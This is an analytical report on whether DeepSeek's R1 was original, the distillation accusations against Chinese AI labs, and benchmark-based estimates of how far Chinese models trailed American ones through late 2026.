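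R1-Zero is a finding even on the sceptical reading. DeepSeek took a model that solved fewer than one problem in six and trained it, using little more than right-or-wrong scores, to solve more than three in four. Before R1, no laboratory had published such a result at this scale with enough detail for others to try the method.

DeepSeek's later work has not clearly met the stricter standard of a new principle. The sparse attention it introduced in 2025, which has a model process only part of the earlier text, reduces the computation transformers need but does not replace them. In its technical report on V4, quoted by Lawfare, DeepSeek said the model trailed the best ones by about three to six months. V4's results therefore do not indicate an important new idea, though a trailing model can still contain one.

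### Did DeepSeek copy Western models?

Hassabis said that DeepSeek seemed to have distilled Western models, though he gave no evidence. The claim also bears on originality, because R1-Zero's results would be much less surprising if OpenAI's models had supplied it with examples of reasoning. Patel and colleagues had also written in January 2025 that some of DeepSeek's data seemed to come from OpenAI's models.

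DeepSeek replied in the peer-reviewed R1 paper and in its exchanges with the reviewers. It said it had trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, without deliberately adding AI-generated text. But it acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

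Sun called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Tunstall said he could not be completely sure, but other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 suggested that DeepSeek's method was good enough without such examples. The web pages are also unlikely to have contained o1's reasoning, because OpenAI kept most of it hidden.

However, DeepSeek did not publish its training data, and its denial does not cover all of it. R1 also learned from about 200,000 examples on subjects other than reasoning, which DeepSeek had used to refine V3. Neither of DeepSeek's statements rules out that some of these examples came from other companies' models.

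American companies made more detailed accusations in 2026. In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February, quoted by TechInformed, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to avoid detection. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of together using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The US government made a similar accusation against China in April, Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

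Much of this evidence concerns later models. A year after R1's release, OpenAI described activity that was still continuing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026, and WDEZ reported that DeepSeek was among the seven Chinese laboratories Anthropic accused of such attacks. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) relays allegations about even newer models. If true, these accusations would make earlier copying more plausible, but they are not evidence of how DeepSeek trained V3 or R1.

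In September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the most direct accusation about those two models in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek had run an organised campaign since at least late 2024 to generate training data for its models, including R1, and had targeted reasoning among other abilities. The agencies may have access to companies' usage records and to intelligence that outside researchers lack, so their statement deserves more weight than Hassabis's remark.

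The details of the agencies' allegation fit the original V3 and R1 poorly. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, some of them after mid-2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, so the list may refer partly to those. The list includes GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which were available in time for the originals, but not o1, the model whose reasoning R1 most resembled.

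China responded publicly by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

It is plausible that DeepSeek used some outputs from American models for the original V3 and R1, as Hassabis said, but the published evidence does not show how much they contributed. These outputs could have improved the models' answers and perhaps given R1-Zero a better starting point. But DeepSeek could not have learned latent attention or the group-comparison method from a chatbot's answers.

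## How far Chinese AI was behind, then and now

People usually measure the gap between Chinese and American AI in months. They take the score a Chinese model has just reached and look up when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model released in December only matches an American one released in June, China is six months behind.

A single benchmark, or standard test, is too narrow to measure the gap between models, so Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

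Such estimates can still mislead. Developers choose which results to publish, and they can train a model on material that resembles a well-known test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. A release date also doesn't show when a company first had the model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, but didn't release it until April 2025. The released o3 scored seven points more than R1. A comparison of only released models in January 2025 would have left out o3 and understated the gap.

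### Estimates from early 2025

In the week DeepSeek released R1, Alphabet's president, Ruth Porat, was at the World Economic Forum in Davos. "We're probably a year-plus ahead in models," she said in an interview for Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley's Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025), but added that "it isn't a foregone conclusion".

Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated a six-month lag in efficiency, but found R1 and OpenAI's o1 almost level in performance. DeepSeek had reported both models' scores on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Erdil still expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because companies tend to publish results that favour their own models.

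The scores that Epoch AI has since calculated support Hassabis on performance. R1 has 139.7 points, and o1, released five weeks earlier, has 142.7. The gap in months depends on how it is measured. No American model had reached R1's score before o1, so by release date R1 was about one month behind. But R1 was also the first Chinese model to beat o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate a gain of three points would take about two and a half months.

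None of these methods gives a gap close to Porat's "year-plus". The best American models of January 2024 score about 126, well below both V3 (133.1) and R1. She may have been thinking of unreleased models.

### Was it the best work out of China?

Hassabis's praise for DeepSeek's model is well supported if he meant R1. Alibaba's strongest model that winter, Qwen2.5-Max, came out five days after R1 and scores 133.4 on Epoch's index, six points below R1. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores don't overlap. V3 was no better than Qwen2.5-Max, so DeepSeek's lead came from the reasoning training it had added. Epoch's table includes no models from other Chinese companies for that winter, so one of them may have had a better model.

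Hassabis could have praised R1 more than he did. Of the models in the table, R1 also scored higher than every Gemini model that Google had released by then. The best of these, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored 136.2, although its range overlaps slightly with R1's.

### What Hassabis said a year later

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis said China's technology was just months behind, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). He put the lag at about six months and called the Western response to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction". He also said Chinese laboratories had not yet shown they could innovate beyond the best existing models.

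TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), a report on Hassabis's CNBC interview, presented the lag as a forecast that China would close the gap within months. These are different claims, because China can stay six months behind indefinitely if both countries advance at the same speed.

Hassabis still held his main judgment from Paris, that Chinese engineers were excellent but had produced no new science. He clarified what he meant by new science by naming the transformer as the kind of breakthrough he had in mind. He was also more critical of the hype, which in Paris he had called only "exaggerated a little bit". His estimate of the gap in months was new, and so was his explanation for the lack of breakthroughs, which he attributed more to "mindset" than to a shortage of technology. He now spoke of Chinese AI in general and gave Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) as examples of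 its progress.

His estimate of six months was reasonable, if slightly generous to China. The best Chinese model at the time, DeepSeek-V3.2, had come out in December 2025 and scored about the same as o3 had in April, seven and a half months earlier. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average, and that every model at the frontier in that period was American.

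Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, disagreed and called China's lag a "fairy tale". But in January 2026 the best American model scored almost nine points higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, a lead of more than half a year's progress. Mensch had a better case on open-weight models, which anyone can download. In November 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and found it more capable than earlier open-weight models (CAISI, 2025). Mistral also releases open-weight models and competes with the big American companies, so Mensch had as much reason to play down their lead as Hassabis had to stress it.

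### The US government's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. It compared R1, an updated R1 and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. V3.1 was the best of the three, but the best American model beat it on almost every test and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity.

The gap varied greatly by subject. In the scores CAISI published that December, V3.1 got 89.0% on a broad test of knowledge and GPT-5 got 89.8%. On a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 got 40%, GPT-5 got 73.5%, and the original R1 got 16.7%.

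CAISI (2026) then tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five subjects and concluded that it was about eight months behind. CAISI estimated an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that equals 50% when ability and difficulty are the same. On the resulting scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 12.5. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a 93% chance.

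On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them were not public, which makes them harder to train for. On one of these two, a test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. On competition mathematics problems, the two models were within three percentage points of each other.

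Epoch AI, which is not part of the government, reached nearly the same result as CAISI. Both found V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months before V4 Pro. The agreement matters because CAISI is not neutral. It belongs to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, greeted the first evaluation with the words "American AI dominates".

### The narrow gap of July 2026

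Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, that new models from Moonshot and Alibaba had seemingly cut the American lead "from months to weeks" (*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had already seen the gap narrow to 6% in June, from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).

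Whether the claim of "weeks" holds depends on which tests one trusts. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) counted that Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published itself, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. British and American government testers found a much larger gap in cybersecurity. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. Another test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control on about 20 of them, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

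Even in cybersecurity, though, the gap had narrowed since 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two open-weight Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like American models released four to seven months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The table below estimates how far Chinese models lagged American ones in two ways, using scores that Epoch AI collected on 1 September 2026. "By date" counts the months since the release of the first American model that scored at least as high. "By points" divides the gap in score with the best American model by 14 points a year. Both measure the lag at the time the Chinese model came out.

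| Chinese model | Score | First US model to reach it | Months behind, by date | Points behind the best US model | Months behind, by points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 10.7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
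| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 | 155.2 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 6.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Kimi K3 was therefore months rather than weeks behind, though it came closer than most Chinese models. Measured by date, R1 came closer to the frontier than any other Chinese model in Epoch's table. R1's abilities therefore gave some basis for the alarm of January 2025, even though the story about its cost was wrong.

Gaps measured in percentages are harder to interpret than gaps measured in months because they depend heavily on how hard the test is. When both models get nearly everything right, the gap will look small however much they differ on harder work. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a Stanford report that put Anthropic's top model 2.7% ahead of DeepSeek's. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, October 2026) gave a national gap of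 about 3%.

### Where things stood in November

In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. At 14 points a year, a model seven points behind the best one trails by half a year. Kimi K3, the best Chinese model in the September table, was much further behind than that:

174 − 157.3 = 16.7 points

16.7 ÷ 14 × 12 = 14.3 months

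This is probably too high. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above the trend, which predicted a best score of about 168 by then. Kimi K3 was nine months behind the trend. Counting from March, when GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score, gives a lag of eight months.

The two scores may also not be strictly comparable. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November. If Kimi K3's score rose by as much, the 14 months would shrink to 12. Chinese companies have also released newer models, such as Z.ai's GLM 5.3, which may score higher than Kimi K3. Eight or nine months is a sensible estimate for November, but could easily be too high.

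On 27 November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. He blamed US export controls, a crackdown on distillation and Chinese chips that were still maturing.

DeepSeek no longer clearly leads in China. In the September table its best model was third, behind Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, although only about two points separated the three and their uncertainty ranges overlapped. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai "minor players" in a field that includes Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu. This does not count against Hassabis, who in February 2025 called DeepSeek's work the best he had seen and did not predict that it would stay ahead.

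### What the gap says about his judgment

A gap of a few months fits Hassabis's remark that DeepSeek's model "changes things on a geopolitical scale". According to Chow, some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead when the United States first restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. A government can plan around a three-year lead much more easily than a six-month one. Use of Chinese models also grew quickly after R1. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025.

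But the gap doesn't show whether DeepSeek used only "known techniques" or how much V3 cost. Benchmarks measure what a model can do, not where its methods came from. A company can stay a few months behind for years by applying other people's published ideas quickly and well.

### Why the gap is not larger

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Efficiency must explain part of how Chinese companies kept up. Brendan Burke, a chip analyst at the Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to cut the calculations in attention roughly tenfold. He thought they did so because they had less computing power. If he is right, the export controls encouraged methods that made the controls less effective.

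Distillation may explain another part, though nobody has published an estimate of how many months it saved. China's foreign ministry called the US agencies' accusations "groundless".

The export controls are hard to judge by the gap alone. The gap shrank while they were in force, so they did not stop Chinese companies from following closely, but it might have closed without them. Smugglers also evaded the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that they moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have also begun to train models without American chips. The food-delivery company Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks the model was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Gul.

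Chips may matter more for overtaking the United States than for keeping up with it. Hassabis thought mindset was the main obstacle to Chinese breakthroughs, but Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, emphasized computing power more. TechCentral.ie reported that Lin gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American giants within three to five years because of the difference in computing infrastructure.
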